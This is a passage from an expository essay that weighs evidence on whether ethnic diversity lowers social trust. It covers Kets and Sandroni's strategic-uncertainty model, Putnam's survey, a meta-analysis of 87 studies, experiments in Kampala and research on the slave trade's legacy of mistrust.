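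Two states are stable because nobody gains by being the only one to change their mind. In one, everyone professes to believe in cooperation, and in the other, everyone professes the opposite. Suppose a clear driveway is worth 1/2 to each neighbor and clearing it takes effort worth 1/3. If only these payoffs counted, people would shovel half the time. If a tenth of their satisfaction comes from norms, divided equally between consistency and agreement, they shovel 67 percent of the time in the first state and 33 percent in the second, even though the payoffs are the same in both.

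In other versions of the model, people can also change how much they care about norms, and a population that starts out uniform may split in two. In one simulation, about two-thirds of people came to cooperate almost always, on principle, while most of the rest hardly ever did. Zimmaro and colleagues find that such splits can appear when the material costs and benefits of cooperation shift. So in a society that is both divided and distrustful, the same pressures may have produced both, rather than the division causing the distrust.

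## Are more diverse places less trusting?

People in diverse places say they trust others a little less, on average, than people in homogeneous places do. Researchers have found this pattern in many countries, but they disagree about how much of it diversity causes. Diverse places also tend to be poorer, and many of their residents belong to groups that report little trust wherever they live.

### Asking people about trust

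Most studies measure trust with one survey question, in which people choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people." Researchers then compare the share who choose the first answer. In the United States, about 40 percent chose it in surveys from 1974 to 1994.

The answers don't always match behavior. *Who trusts others?* (Alesina and La Ferrara, 2002) describes an experiment in which Harvard undergraduates answered the question and, three weeks later, played games that tested trust. Students who had said that people can be trusted did not act trustingly in the games, but they did act in a trustworthy way. This fits the false consensus that Butler and colleagues found in Rome, where trustworthy students expected others to be like them. A low score may therefore partly reflect how trustworthy people are, as well as what they expect of others.

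### Measuring diversity

Economists usually measure diversity with the fractionalization index, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. To calculate it, they square each group's share of the population, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. In a town where 80 percent of people belong to one group and 20 percent to another, two random people belong to the same group with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the index is 0.32. An even split between two groups gives 0.5. Four groups with shares of 55, 25, 15 and 5 percent give 0.61.

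In Kets and Sandroni's valley, this index tracks strategic uncertainty exactly. With the culture strength and cultural distance used earlier, the chance that two random hunters share an impulse falls by about 2.6 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the index.

The index also ignores how different the groups are from one another. A town of Swedes and Norwegians can get the same score as a town of Irish and Indians. Alesina and La Ferrara tried to limit this problem by combining 35 national origins into 10 broader categories. The index doesn't depend on which group is larger either, so a town that is 80 percent white and 20 percent black scores the same as one with the shares reversed.

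### Early studies

In 1997, Knack and Keefer used the World Values Survey's version of the trust question to compare 29 market economies. They found more trust in ethnically homogeneous countries. Kets and Sandroni cite this work for the "empirical finding" that strategic uncertainty limits trust and cooperation in diverse societies.

Knack and Keefer did not measure strategic uncertainty, though. The trust question can't distinguish people who are sure that most others would cheat them from people who have no idea what others would do, since both would probably say that you can't be too careful. Kets and Sandroni quote Knack and Keefer's passage about people lacking "mutual expectations about behavior," but they offered this as an explanation for the pattern and did not observe it.

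The quotation also begins with "in diverse societies" in brackets, where Knack and Keefer wrote about *polarized* societies. A society of ten equal groups scores 0.9 on the fractionalization index and a society of two equal groups scores 0.5, but most people would call the society with two groups more polarized.

Alesina and La Ferrara compared places within the United States, which avoids many of the differences in law and government that complicate comparisons between countries. They used the General Social Survey, which interviews about 1,500 Americans in a typical year, and could match about two-thirds of respondents to a metropolitan area. Their main analysis covers about 7,200 people and takes into account each person's age, sex, race, education and income, along with the area's size, median income and crime rate.

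The racial fractionalization index ranged from 0.06 in the least mixed metropolitan area to 0.61 in the most mixed. Alesina and La Ferrara estimated that moving from the first to the second would lower the probability of trusting others by 12 percentage points. For comparison, these are some of their other estimates:

| Comparison | Difference in the probability of trusting others (percentage points) |
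|---|---|
| Less than 12 years of education, compared with more than 16 | −31 |
| Black, compared with other races | −24 |
| Most racially mixed area, compared with the least mixed | −12 |
| Divorced or separated | −5 |
| Illness, financial trouble or another trauma in the past year | −2 |

The 12 points come from comparing the two extremes. For a more typical difference between areas (one standard deviation), the estimate is 3 points, or 5 when Alesina and La Ferrara left out the most unusual observations. Income inequality was also associated with lower trust, but the association was no longer significant once they accounted for racial mix.

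A mix of national ancestries made no significant difference to trust, and neither did a person's own religion. This makes it harder to treat the results as evidence about culture. Race in the United States also reflects a long history of discrimination, which gives people reasons for distrust that have nothing to do with guessing each other's impulses. But the great-grandchildren of Irish and Italian immigrants may no longer be culturally distant from each other, in which case ancestry would be a poor measure of culture.

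Alesina and La Ferrara also anticipated the idea of a low-trust trap. They suggested that communities might have two equilibria, one in which trust leads to more trust and one in which low trust leaves people with fewer chances to build it. They thought the second was more likely in diverse communities. They could not test this with their data, because a single difference of 12 points is equally consistent with a smooth decline in trust as diversity rises.

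### Putnam's survey

Putnam (2007), in *E Pluribus Unum*, used a much larger American survey from 2000. It covered about 30,000 people, including a national sample of 3,000 and separate samples from 41 communities. Putnam knew almost every respondent's census tract, so he could compare people by the mix of their own neighborhood instead of a whole metropolitan area.

In the Dakotas, where nearly everyone was white, 70 to 80 percent of people said they trusted their neighbors a lot. In Los Angeles and San Francisco, about 30 percent did. Big cities differ from the rural Midwest in many other ways, but Putnam reported that the link between diversity and lower trust remained after he accounted for 20 or 30 other possible explanations suggested by colleagues.

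Putnam's most surprising finding was that people in diverse neighborhoods also had less trust in their own race. Most earlier researchers believed either that people who live among other groups come to trust them more (contact theory), or that they compete with those groups, trust them less and stick more closely to their own (conflict theory). Putnam pointed out that both sides assumed that trust in one's own group rises when trust in outsiders falls, and that almost nobody had tested this. He found that the two could fall together. People in diverse neighborhoods also had fewer friends and gave less help to others, a pattern he called "hunkering down," although he expected it to fade in the long run.

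The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Special Diversity* that diversity "barely matters" in Putnam's own statistical analysis. Black and Hispanic respondents, people with low incomes and people in poor areas all reported less trust, and once these differences are accounted for, diversity itself explains little. Caplan also considers the effects of race and poverty modest. He and Putnam disagree more about whether the link between diversity and trust is large enough to worry about than about whether it exists.

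Some of the evidence comes from how people behave rather than from surveys. Putnam cites research on the Union Army in the American Civil War, in which soldiers deserted more often from companies whose members differed more in age, hometown and occupation. Nearly all of these men were white. Other studies he cites found less carpooling in more diverse American neighborhoods, more defaults in more diverse credit cooperatives in Peru, and less voluntary fundraising for schools in more diverse districts of Kenya. These results are more relevant to Kets and Sandroni's model than survey answers are, because the model predicts cooperation.

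### Combining 87 studies

Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov's (2020) meta-analysis, *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*, combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies of the places where people live, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It converted every estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely diversity and trust are related after a study has accounted for other factors. Partial correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.

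The average was −0.026, with a standard error of 0.004, so it is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. As a rough guide, if 40 percent of people trust others, that share would be about 1.3 percentage points lower in a place one standard deviation more diverse. At that rate, the gap in trust between the least and most racially mixed metropolitan areas in Alesina and La Ferrara's data would be about 5 points instead of 12.

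The correlation is low partly because most differences in trust are between people who live in the same place. Only 5 to 10 percent of the variation is between places, so even if diversity explained all of that, the correlation would be no stronger than about −0.32. But if places account for 10 percent of the variation, diversity explains less than 1 percent of the differences in trust between places. Dinesen and colleagues conclude that "apocalyptic claims" about diversity and trust are exaggerated.

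A small average doesn't rule out large effects in some places. In Kets and Sandroni's model, diversity can end cooperation, raise it or make no difference, depending on the payoffs and initial trust, so the average over many places could be small. A few of the 87 studies found more trust in diverse places, but most of these results were not statistically significant, and the largest came from an unusual sample, Detroit in the 1970s.

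### Neighbors, strangers and countries

The link between diversity and lower trust is about twice as strong for trust in neighbors as for trust in people in general. Studies in Britain and Sweden found a significant link only for neighbors. In the United States, Australia, Norway and Denmark, researchers have also found that people in more diverse places have less trust in people in general.

Trust in neighbors can fall without anyone becoming more suspicious. Suppose a woman trusts 60 percent of her own group and 50 percent of everyone else. If nine in ten of her neighbors belong to her group, she trusts 59 percent of them. If half do, she trusts 55 percent, though her opinion of each group hasn't changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dinesen and colleagues confirmed Putnam's finding that people in diverse places also trust their own group less. The link between diversity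 and lower trust was weakest, and not statistically significant, for trust in other groups, which is the opposite of what conflict theory predicts.

The link between diversity and lower trust is almost three times as strong when researchers measure the diversity of a neighborhood as when they measure the diversity of a country. For whole countries, the average link is not significantly different from zero. So there is good evidence that people in mixed neighborhoods are less trusting, but much less evidence that people in diverse societies are. This weakens the support that Kets and Sandroni can draw from Knack and Keefer's comparison of countries.

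### Is it diversity, or who lives there?

Average trust can be lower in diverse places even if diversity doesn't change how much anyone trusts others. Suppose that 45 percent of white people and 21 percent of black people trust others, wherever they live. Then 45 percent of people in an all-white town would trust others, compared with 33 percent in a town that is half white and half black. Researchers call this 12-point difference a compositional effect.

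Alesina and La Ferrara compared people of the same race, so their 12-point difference is not of this kind. But other differences could have a similar effect. Poor neighborhoods, for example, tend to be both diverse and distrustful, perhaps because cheap housing attracts newcomers and poverty makes people wary.

In *Love Thy Neighbor?*, Abascal and Baldassarri (2015) reanalyzed Putnam's data and at first found the same link between diversity and lower trust. The link disappeared when they controlled for other features of the neighborhoods and the people in them, including the share of white residents. They concluded that race, economic conditions and how long people stay in one place explain trust better than diversity does.

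Dinesen and colleagues reply that some of these other features are themselves measures of diversity. In a neighborhood with only two groups and a white majority, the share of white residents determines the fractionalization index. If 80 percent are white, for example, the index is 0.32. When an analysis holds the white share constant, the index can't vary, so the analysis can't find an effect of diversity even if there is one. Real neighborhoods have more than two groups, but the two measures are still closely correlated.

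Alesina and La Ferrara found a similar pattern. Their estimate for the mix of ancestries was negative on its own but became positive when they included racial mix, though neither estimate was statistically significant. Dinesen and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysis could not separate the two kinds of diversity.

This is a good reply to the claim that the link disappears, but it doesn't answer another of Abascal and Baldassarri's points, that the same index means different things to different people. Suppose one neighborhood is 95 percent white and 5 percent black, with an index of about 0.1, and another is 55 percent white and 45 percent black, with an index of about 0.5. A white resident who moves from the first to the second will have more neighbors of another race, but a black resident who makes the same move will have fewer. Abascal and Baldassarri therefore analyzed the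 groups separately, and found that living among other groups went with lower trust only for white people. Kets and Sandroni's model doesn't predict this difference, because it assumes that both groups find outsiders equally hard to predict.

The wider set of studies suggests that composition explains only part of the link between diversity and trust. The link shrinks by about a third when a study accounts for whether each respondent belongs to a minority. Accounting for people's income and education, the area's poverty or its crime rate makes no significant difference. Dinesen and colleagues also looked separately at 132 estimates from studies that met stricter standards, which were to use a single measure of diversity, apply it to small neighborhoods, and account for minority status, income and local poverty. The average was −0.028, almost the same as before.

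None of this proves that diversity reduces trust. Researchers can control only for what they have measured, and it isn't always clear what they should control for. If diversity leads to more crime and crime makes people wary, controlling for crime would hide part of diversity's effect. But if crime drives down rents and cheap housing attracts immigrants, failing to control for crime would exaggerate that effect.

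### People who didn't choose their company

People also choose where to live. Mixed neighborhoods will look more trusting than they otherwise would if wary people avoid them, and less trusting if trusting people can more easily afford to leave. Comparing residents at a single point in time can't rule out either possibility.

One way around this is to follow the same people over time, as Dinesen and coauthors did in Denmark, using detailed official records of who works where. Employees whose workplaces became more diverse came to trust people in general less. Because the study compares each person only with their earlier self, the result can't be due to a lifelong habit of suspicion. It could still be due to something else that changed at the same time, such as a move to a worse job. A Swedish study of workplaces also found less trust in diverse ones, but the differences were not statistically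 significant.

Another way is to study people who have little say in who they live with, such as soldiers. During the Second World War, researchers asked white American soldiers how they would feel about having black platoons in their company. Of those who had no contact with black troops, 62 percent were opposed, compared with 7 percent of those whose company already included black troops. The army decided where these men served, so the gap is unlikely to come from tolerant soldiers choosing mixed companies. But 46 percent of the soldiers in mixed companies still opposed integration as an army-wide policy.

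In a more recent field experiment in Norway, military recruits shared rooms for eight weeks, some of them with members of ethnic minorities. In trust games afterward, those who had lived with minority recruits trusted members of minorities more. Dinesen and colleagues find this convincing but doubt that it applies widely, since few people have such close and prolonged contact with their neighbors.

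The Danish and Norwegian results may not conflict, because the Danish researchers asked about trust in people in general, while the Norwegian games measured trust in minorities. A recruit could come to trust minorities after living with them without becoming more trusting of strangers in general.

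## Is strategic uncertainty the reason diverse places trust less?

Suppose a poor neighborhood floods unless its residents clear the storm drains. If fewer people help on mixed streets than on homogeneous ones, there are at least five possible reasons.

Groups on a mixed street may want different things. For example, one may live on low ground and want flood protection, while the other lives uphill and would rather have a night watchman. People may be less willing to work when outsiders share the benefit, or may find it harder to identify and shame someone from another group who didn't help. Mixed streets may also have more residents who have learned from poverty or discrimination not to rely on anyone. Or, as in Kets and Sandroni's model, residents may be glad to help if others do, but be less sure whether neighbors from another group will help.

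Several of these explanations could be true at once. To tell them apart, researchers can look at when the shortfall in trust appears and when it goes away.

| Explanation | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Groups want different things | No shortfall for projects that all groups want equally |
| People favor their own group | People give more to insiders even when nobody can see who gave |
| Offenders are harder to find and punish across groups | No shortfall when people are anonymous, or when a third party can punish everyone |
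| Deprivation or discrimination | Disadvantaged people trust less even among their own group |
| Strategic uncertainty | No shortfall once people know what others will do, and a reversal where trust is high |

Abascal and Baldassarri's preferred explanation for the American survey data is close to deprivation. Deprivation could also make strategic uncertainty worse. A laborer who gives up a day's wages to clear a drain alone loses more than a neighbor with savings, so the laborer needs more confidence that others will help. In Kets and Sandroni's example, a larger loss from being exploited could end cooperation in a split society but not in a homogeneous one.

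Kets and Sandroni accept that rival explanations can account for some of the evidence they discuss, but argue that no existing model accounts for all of it. This is a weak argument for their own model, since low trust, conformism and outdated work practices may well have different causes.

### The Kampala experiments

*Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues, 2007) comes closest to testing these explanations against one another. The researchers recruited 300 randomly chosen residents of Mulago-Kyebando, a poor and ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where services such as security, garbage collection and drain maintenance depend almost entirely on volunteers. They had already surveyed 594 local informants in the surrounding district and found that more diverse neighborhoods were less likely to have organized against crime.

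The residents played several games for money, each designed to isolate one explanation. In most of the games, a computer showed photographs of the players, and the researchers did not mention ethnicity. Players never had the same partner twice and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience. Afterward, they guessed the ethnic groups of people in the photographs and were right only about half the time. The researchers therefore also analyzed the games by how likely a player was to think a partner belonged to their own group.

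Because the same people met both insiders and outsiders at random, poverty can't explain why they treated the two differently.

### Different wants and favoritism

The researchers asked residents whether drains, garbage collection or security mattered most and how the neighborhood should provide them. They compared nine ethnic groups with the largest one, the Baganda, on six questions. Only four of the 54 differences were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. These four also disappeared when the researchers compared people living in the same area. However, the researchers had chosen issues that concerned residents in general, not the ones most likely to divide ethnic groups.

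A test for favoritism gave each player ten 100-shilling coins, worth about a day's average income, to divide between themselves and two people shown in photographs. No one watched, and the recipients did not know who the giver was. Players kept 540 shillings on average and gave 230 to each recipient, but they gave no more to their own group than to outsiders. In another version, players divided two 500-shilling coins and nobody could receive both, so one of the three people got nothing. Players still showed no significant preference for their own group.

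### Working together and finding people

In the puzzle game, two players sat on either side of a low partition, each with two pieces of a four-piece jigsaw. They could talk but could not show each other their pieces. Pairs from the same ethnic group solved 48 percent of the puzzles, compared with 38 percent for mixed pairs. There were only 73 same-group pairs, so the difference could be real or due to chance. In another game, one player explained from a distance how to open a combination lock, and same-group pairs did no better than mixed ones.

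People from the same culture might do better at such tasks if they can predict each other more easily. But these players could talk, unlike the hunters in Kets and Sandroni's valley. In a closer test, pairs would have to make matching choices without talking, and none of these games required that.

The researchers then sent 148 players to find a stranger, given only a photograph, a name and the part of town where they lived. Anyone who succeeded within three hours earned 20,000 shillings, more than half the average monthly income, and the reward shrank after that. Players found 43 percent of targets from their own group and 28 percent of those from other groups. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, but it fits the idea that people can more easily track down an offender from their own group.

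### What changed when people were visible

The researchers also ran the coin games with the giver's photograph visible to the recipients. This mainly affected the players they called egoists, the 40 percent who had always kept one of the two 500-shilling coins when nobody could see them. When recipients could see them, egoists gave 23 to 52 shillings more to their own group than to outsiders, depending on how the researchers defined a group. The other players did not favor their own group. The pattern was similar with the 500-shilling coins, but the effect of visibility on favoritism was not statistically significant.

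Strategic uncertainty does not easily explain this result, because the recipient makes no decision for the giver to predict. The egoists were more likely worried about what people from their own group would think or do later, although nobody could punish them within the game.

Habyarimana and colleagues suggest that punishment could matter in two ways. People may want to punish anyone who is selfish but be able to reach only members of their own group. Or they may be able to punish anyone but expect punishment only from their own group, which has a norm of returning favors and punishing those who don't. If only the ease of finding someone mattered, others who are easy to find, such as older people and Muslims, should also have given more only when they were visible. The researchers found no sign of that, so they lean toward the explanation based on norms, with ease of finding people as a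 contributing factor.

### A prisoner's dilemma, with and without an enforcer

Players also took part in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep a 1,000-shilling note or contribute it to a joint project. They received 1,500 each if both contributed and 1,000 each if neither did. If only one contributed, that player got 750 and the other got 1,750.

Overall, players contributed 56 percent of the time. They were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute with someone they saw as a member of their own group than with an outsider. Among egoists, the gap was 29 points.

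This looks like what Kets and Sandroni would expect, but contributing always earns a player 250 shillings less than keeping the note, so guessing a partner's choice better wouldn't help anyone who cares only about money. It would help people who would rather return a partner's contribution than keep the note. The game would then be a stag hunt for them, and greater confidence that members of their own group will contribute could explain the gap. Habyarimana and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

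In another version, a third player could act as an enforcer, paying 500 shillings to take away all of another player's earnings for the round. The overall contribution rate rose to 62 percent, egoists' rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, and the gap between insiders and outsiders disappeared.

Enforcers punished about a third of the players who kept their notes and a sixth of those who contributed. At those rates, the game becomes a stag hunt even for people who care only about money:

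| Your choice | Expected earnings if partner contributes | Expected earnings if partner keeps the note |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1,250 | 625 |
| Keep the note | 1,167 | 667 |

In this game, contributing is the better choice for anyone who thinks the partner is more than one-third likely to contribute. Its payoffs therefore suit Kets and Sandroni's model better than those of the other Kampala games. Players treated insiders and outsiders alike.

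The result doesn't refute the model, though. If both actions are equally likely to be salient, a culture strength of 0.9 and a cultural distance of 0.8 would lead everyone to contribute with outsiders but only half of people to contribute with insiders. A strength of 0.6 would lead everyone to contribute with both groups, so the model can account for the lack of a gap, but not for players keeping the note in 38 percent of choices. The players also didn't know how often enforcers would punish.

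The result fits the punishment explanation better, because the gap should close when a third party can punish everyone. But the fit is imperfect, because the threat of punishment did not increase cooperation more within groups than between them. Habyarimana and colleagues had expected it to, since 58 percent of enforcers who were not egoists punished a player who kept the note when all three players were from the same group, compared with 35 percent in mixed groups.

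### Can the two explanations be separated?

The experiments in this part of Kampala are evidence against the explanations that groups want different things and that people simply favor their own group. They support an explanation based on norms and punishment, but they don't rule out strategic uncertainty. They can't fully separate these two explanations because the photographs suggested a partner's group, which could change what a player expected from that partner, and also made players recognizable, so they could worry about later consequences. A future experiment could tell players their partner's group without showing faces. If people still cooperated more with members of their own group, fear of later punishment would be an unlikely explanation.

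The two explanations also overlap in theory. A woman who knows that her group shames people who don't help with the drain has good reason to expect its members to turn up. Punishment, or the prospect of it, makes her neighbors predictable. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, a page about the Kampala project, describes the norms as letting people in homogeneous communities cooperate "without the fear of getting cheated." The same fear holds people back in Kets and Sandroni's repeated game, where cooperators punish any betrayal by using grim trigger.

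The explanations differ more clearly in their remedies. Telling people more about other groups' intentions should help if they could punish anyone who cheats but don't know what to expect, even without new means of enforcement. It will do little if they already expect everyone to cooperate but can't punish those who cheat.

Punishment may also depend on status. In *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities*, Winter and Zhang (2018) ran a field experiment on how residents of mixed German neighborhoods respond to people who break social norms. Members of the native majority sanctioned offenders more actively, and members of ethnic minorities were more likely to be sanctioned. If people mainly held back from sanctioning outsiders, minorities in neighborhoods with many natives should have attracted fewer sanctions. Winter and Zhang attribute the pattern to the groups' unequal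 status, so discrimination and punishment may also be hard to separate. In Kets and Sandroni's model, by contrast, neither group has more power than the other.

### Is an ethnic group a culture?

The Kampala researchers compared ethnic groups, as do most studies of diversity and trust. Kets and Sandroni's model is about groups whose members share a way of interpreting situations, and these may not be the same as ethnic groups.

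Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) examined how much ethnic groups in 76 countries differ in norms, values and attitudes in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*. They found that ethnicity helps predict people's survey answers, but answers vary much more within groups than between them. In an earlier summary of the research, *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), they reported that differences between ethnic groups account for only about 1.2 percent of a country's cultural variation on average.

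In their example, a country has two ethnic groups, the Amhara and the Oromo, who are asked whether children should be obedient. If two-thirds of each group say yes, none of the variation in answers is between groups, whereas all of it is between groups if all the Amhara say yes and all the Oromo say no. With two groups of equal size, a between-group share of 1.2 percent would mean that roughly 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other say yes.

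In the evenly split valley, by contrast, two random hunters have different impulses 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for two hunters from the same group. The 12.8-point difference means that 42 percent of the variation in impulses is between groups. To bring that share down to 1.2 percent, the culture strength would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.59, or the cultural distance from 0.8 to about 0.014. In either case, mixing the groups would lower the chance that two people share an impulse by less than one percentage point. If impulses are distributed like survey answers, ethnic diversity should hardly affect strategic uncertainty in a typical country.

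Ethnic diversity is also a poor measure of how much a country's people differ in their values. Desmet and colleagues measured cultural diversity as the chance that two random people give different answers to a random survey question, and found essentially no correlation with ethnic diversity. Egypt and Pakistan are ethnically diverse but culturally fairly homogeneous, while Germany and South Korea are the reverse. Researchers who find a weak link between ethnic diversity and trust may therefore learn little about how differences in mental models affect trust.

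Groups that share values may still have different expectations. Two groups may agree that neighbors should help to clear a drain, while one expects people to wait for an elder to call them and the other expects them to just turn up. Each could mistake the other's habits for laziness, although both would give the same answers to a survey about helping others. The survey question about trust has the same limitation. In an example from the American Economic Association's *Diverse countries, diverse cultures* (2017), 30 percent of every ethnic group agree that you need to be careful about trusting people, which makes the groups culturally similar on that question. They could still disagree about when care is necessary.

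The overlap between ethnicity and culture does seem to matter where it is larger, as it tends to be in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Desmet and colleagues found that countries with more overlap provide fewer public goods and have more civil conflict, while ethnic diversity by itself makes no difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in overlap goes with a 17 percent increase in the probability of conflict. These results fit the idea that diversity causes trouble when groups have difficulty predicting each other, but they fit the idea that groups want different things at least as well, because the researchers' definition of culture includes preferences.

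### Predictions that could settle the question

Kets and Sandroni's model makes some predictions that most of its rivals don't share. The clearest concern the cost of being exploited. In their repeated game, suppose initial trust is 0.4 and nothing changes except the payoff to someone who cooperates with a defector. The percentages of pairs who cooperate are then:

| Payoff when exploited | Confidence needed (%) | Homogeneous society | Evenly split society |
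|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23 | 33 | 100 |
| 0 | 50 | 33 | 27 |
| −1 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| −3 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

As the loss from being exploited grows, the split society goes from cooperating much more than the undivided one to slightly less, then much less, and the gap finally disappears when nobody in either society cooperates. If people simply favored their own group, the split society would never have a reason to cooperate more.

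The effect of patience is another way to tell the explanations apart. In Kets and Sandroni's model, a fall in the discount factor can do more harm in diverse communities. The punishment explanation arguably implies the opposite, because if homogeneous communities cooperate out of fear of later punishment, they have more cooperation to lose when people start moving away and can escape it.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that diverse societies should cooperate more than homogeneous ones when initial trust is high. Finding that diversity reduces cooperation equally at low and high trust would be strong evidence against the model, unless the loss from being exploited were so large that this reversal would require near-certain trust.

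As of late 2026, no one seems to have tested these predictions directly in the field. The laboratory experiments on repeated games varied how much players lost when exploited but not the players' cultures, and the Kampala experiments varied the partner's group but not the loss from being exploited. Kets and Sandroni also don't count Le Coq and colleagues' experiment with fans of Klee and Kandinsky as a test of their mechanism, because sorting people by their taste in paintings was not designed to change their beliefs about each other in a consistent way.

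## Does lower trust in diverse places last, and what raises it?

Putnam expected diversity's harm to trust to be temporary. He wrote that successful immigrant societies eventually overcome it by creating new kinds of solidarity that cut across groups, and identities broad enough to include everyone. His examples came from the US military, religious institutions and earlier waves of American immigration. As Wilson Quarterly's *The Downside of Diversity* describes his argument, immigrants from Eastern Europe once married only each other, as did those from Southern Europe, but by 1990 only a fifth of white Americans had a spouse of their own ethnic background.

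Kets and Sandroni doubt that trust will recover on its own, because people who fear betrayal may never have the cooperative experiences that would reassure them. But Putnam's broader identities could help without requiring anyone to take a risk on a stranger. Children from two groups can go to the same schools and grow up with the same stories, which in Kets and Sandroni's model would reduce the cultural distance between the groups.

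A fairly small reduction in cultural distance can be enough to restore cooperation. In the harsher version of the repeated game, where an exploited partner gets −1, nobody in the evenly split society cooperates when initial trust is 0.4 and cultural distance is about 0.79. If the distance fell to 0.65 and initial trust stayed the same, people with an impulse to cooperate would have just enough confidence to act on it, and 28 percent of pairs would cooperate, compared with 33 percent in a homogeneous society.

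Kets and Sandroni accept that shared expectations would promote cooperation, but they think distrust between groups may persist "without any interventions." So the dispute is partly about whether groups grow more alike on their own. The marriage figures suggest that some do over several generations, but the figures cover only white Americans and don't show that trust recovered as a result.

### Twelve years of religious change

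Much more evidence concerns religion. Ramos, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *Humans adapt to social diversity over time*, used three international surveys to study how people's quality of life changes when their country becomes more religiously diverse. They measured quality of life by combining answers about happiness, satisfaction and health. They measured diversity with the fractionalization index, based on the religions respondents reported.

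In all three surveys, people reported a lower quality of life when their country was more diverse than its own average. This link disappeared within four to eight years:

| Survey | Countries | People | Years until the link disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinobarómetro | 18 | 51,401 | 4 |
| World Values Survey | 68 | 160,645 | 6 |
| European Social Survey | 27 | 126,634 | 8 |

Ramos and colleagues suggest that Europeans may take longer to adjust because more of their countries started out religiously homogeneous, with fewer existing ties between groups.

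Quality of life isn't the same as trust, and only one wave of the European survey, from 2014, allowed Ramos and colleagues to study trust and contact between groups as well. They related the answers of 33,719 people in 21 countries to the change in religious diversity over the previous two years and, separately, over the previous 12. Trust was lower where diversity had risen, but the shortfall was only a quarter as large when the same rise had taken place over 12 years instead of two.

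Even that quarter may overstate the lasting damage. If diversity rose steadily for 12 years, a sixth of the rise came in the last two. If that recent rise had its full short-term effect, the earlier rise would need to have kept only about a tenth of its original effect to produce the 12-year result. This calculation is rough, since real changes aren't steady and the data cover only 21 countries, but it favors Putnam's forecast.

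The evidence that contact caused the recovery is weaker. In countries where diversity rose more over 12 years, people reported more contact with other ethnic groups, and people with more contact were more trusting. But this additional trust offset only about 6 percent of the loss in quality of life associated with lower trust. Contact was also linked to a better quality of life apart from its link to trust, which offset another 36 percent. The remaining loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

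Ramos and colleagues also found no significant link between diversity and contact over two years, and concluded that contact takes time to develop. But the two-year estimate was the larger of the two (7.6, compared with 4.0) and much less precise, so it doesn't show that contact grew slowly.

The survey asked how often people had any contact with other ethnic groups while out and about, such as in shops or on public transport. That contact could be as slight as sitting next to someone on a bus, which is hardly the cooperative experience Kets and Sandroni have in mind. The questions about trust can't show whether people became better at predicting others or just came to think better of them. Each wave also measures its respondents at only one point in time, and Ramos and colleagues rule out causal conclusions.

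They found no significant difference in quality of life between countries that were more and less diverse on average, which they treat as evidence about the long term. Dinesen and colleagues similarly found that the link between diversity and trust is close to zero for whole countries. If diversity trapped most societies in low trust, such comparisons should show it, but they could easily miss a trap that affects only societies where initial trust is low.

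### Mistrust after the slave trade

Trust can also stay low for generations. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) studied whether Africans whose ancestors suffered most from slave raids are less trusting today. They estimated how many people the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades took from each ethnic group, then compared these estimates with answers to a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 countries.

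At first, most slaves were captives from wars and large raids. Later, people increasingly sold those close to them into slavery, sometimes to get guns for protection. In the 1840s, the missionary Sigismund Koelle recorded how 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had seized just over 40 percent of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20 percent. An earlier account describes households near the ports of Guinea-Bissau that took in travelers from the interior, invited them to a party on a ship and sold them there.

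The survey asked people how much they trusted others, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Nunn and Wantchekon measured a group's exposure to the slave trade by the number of slaves taken relative to its land area, on a logarithmic scale. For every one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, trust in neighbors was 0.15 points lower, equivalent to 15 in every 100 people moving down one step, such as from "somewhat" to "just a little." Trust in people's own ethnic group was 0.14 points lower, trust in relatives 0.13 points lower, and trust in other ethnic groups 0.09 points lower.

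Slave traders might have taken more people from groups that were already distrustful. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, which affected how many people the traders took. Africans whose ancestors lived further inland are more trusting today, but distance from the coast isn't significantly related to trust in Europe or Asia. This is good evidence that the slave trade reduced trust, as long as distance from the coast didn't affect African trust in some other way.

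This doesn't show that diversity causes mistrust. The analysis held constant both the ethnic mix of each person's district and the share of people there from the person's own group. In Kets and Sandroni's terms, the slave trade lowered initial trust without necessarily making people from other cultures harder to predict. The shortfall in trust was smallest toward other ethnic groups, where it should have been largest if difficulty in predicting outsiders were the cause. However, the differences between the estimates are within the margin of error.

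Nunn and Wantchekon also compared the history of people's ethnic groups with the history of the places where they now live. Ancestry mattered at least twice as much as place. This suggests that people carry mistrust with them when they move, as they would if they had learned it from their parents. But some of the mistrust may be justified. The link between the slave trade and trust in local councils shrank by almost half when Nunn and Wantchekon accounted for how trustworthy people considered their council.

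A century of mistrust could mean that these groups are trapped, perhaps because cautious parents raise cautious children, as in Guiso and colleagues' model. It could also mean that the effects are fading slowly, as Nunn and Wantchekon acknowledge. They point to research on Germany, where 45 years of division left East and West Germans with different views of government. The researchers estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

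If mistrust faded at the same pace relative to the length of the shock, the effects of a 400-year slave trade would last about 180 to 360 more years. After a century of steady decline, 44 to 72 percent of the original effect would remain, so a large effect today doesn't prove there is a trap. Repeated surveys could give better evidence, because the trust gap between more and less exposed groups should shrink if the effect is fading and stay the same if those groups are in a trap.

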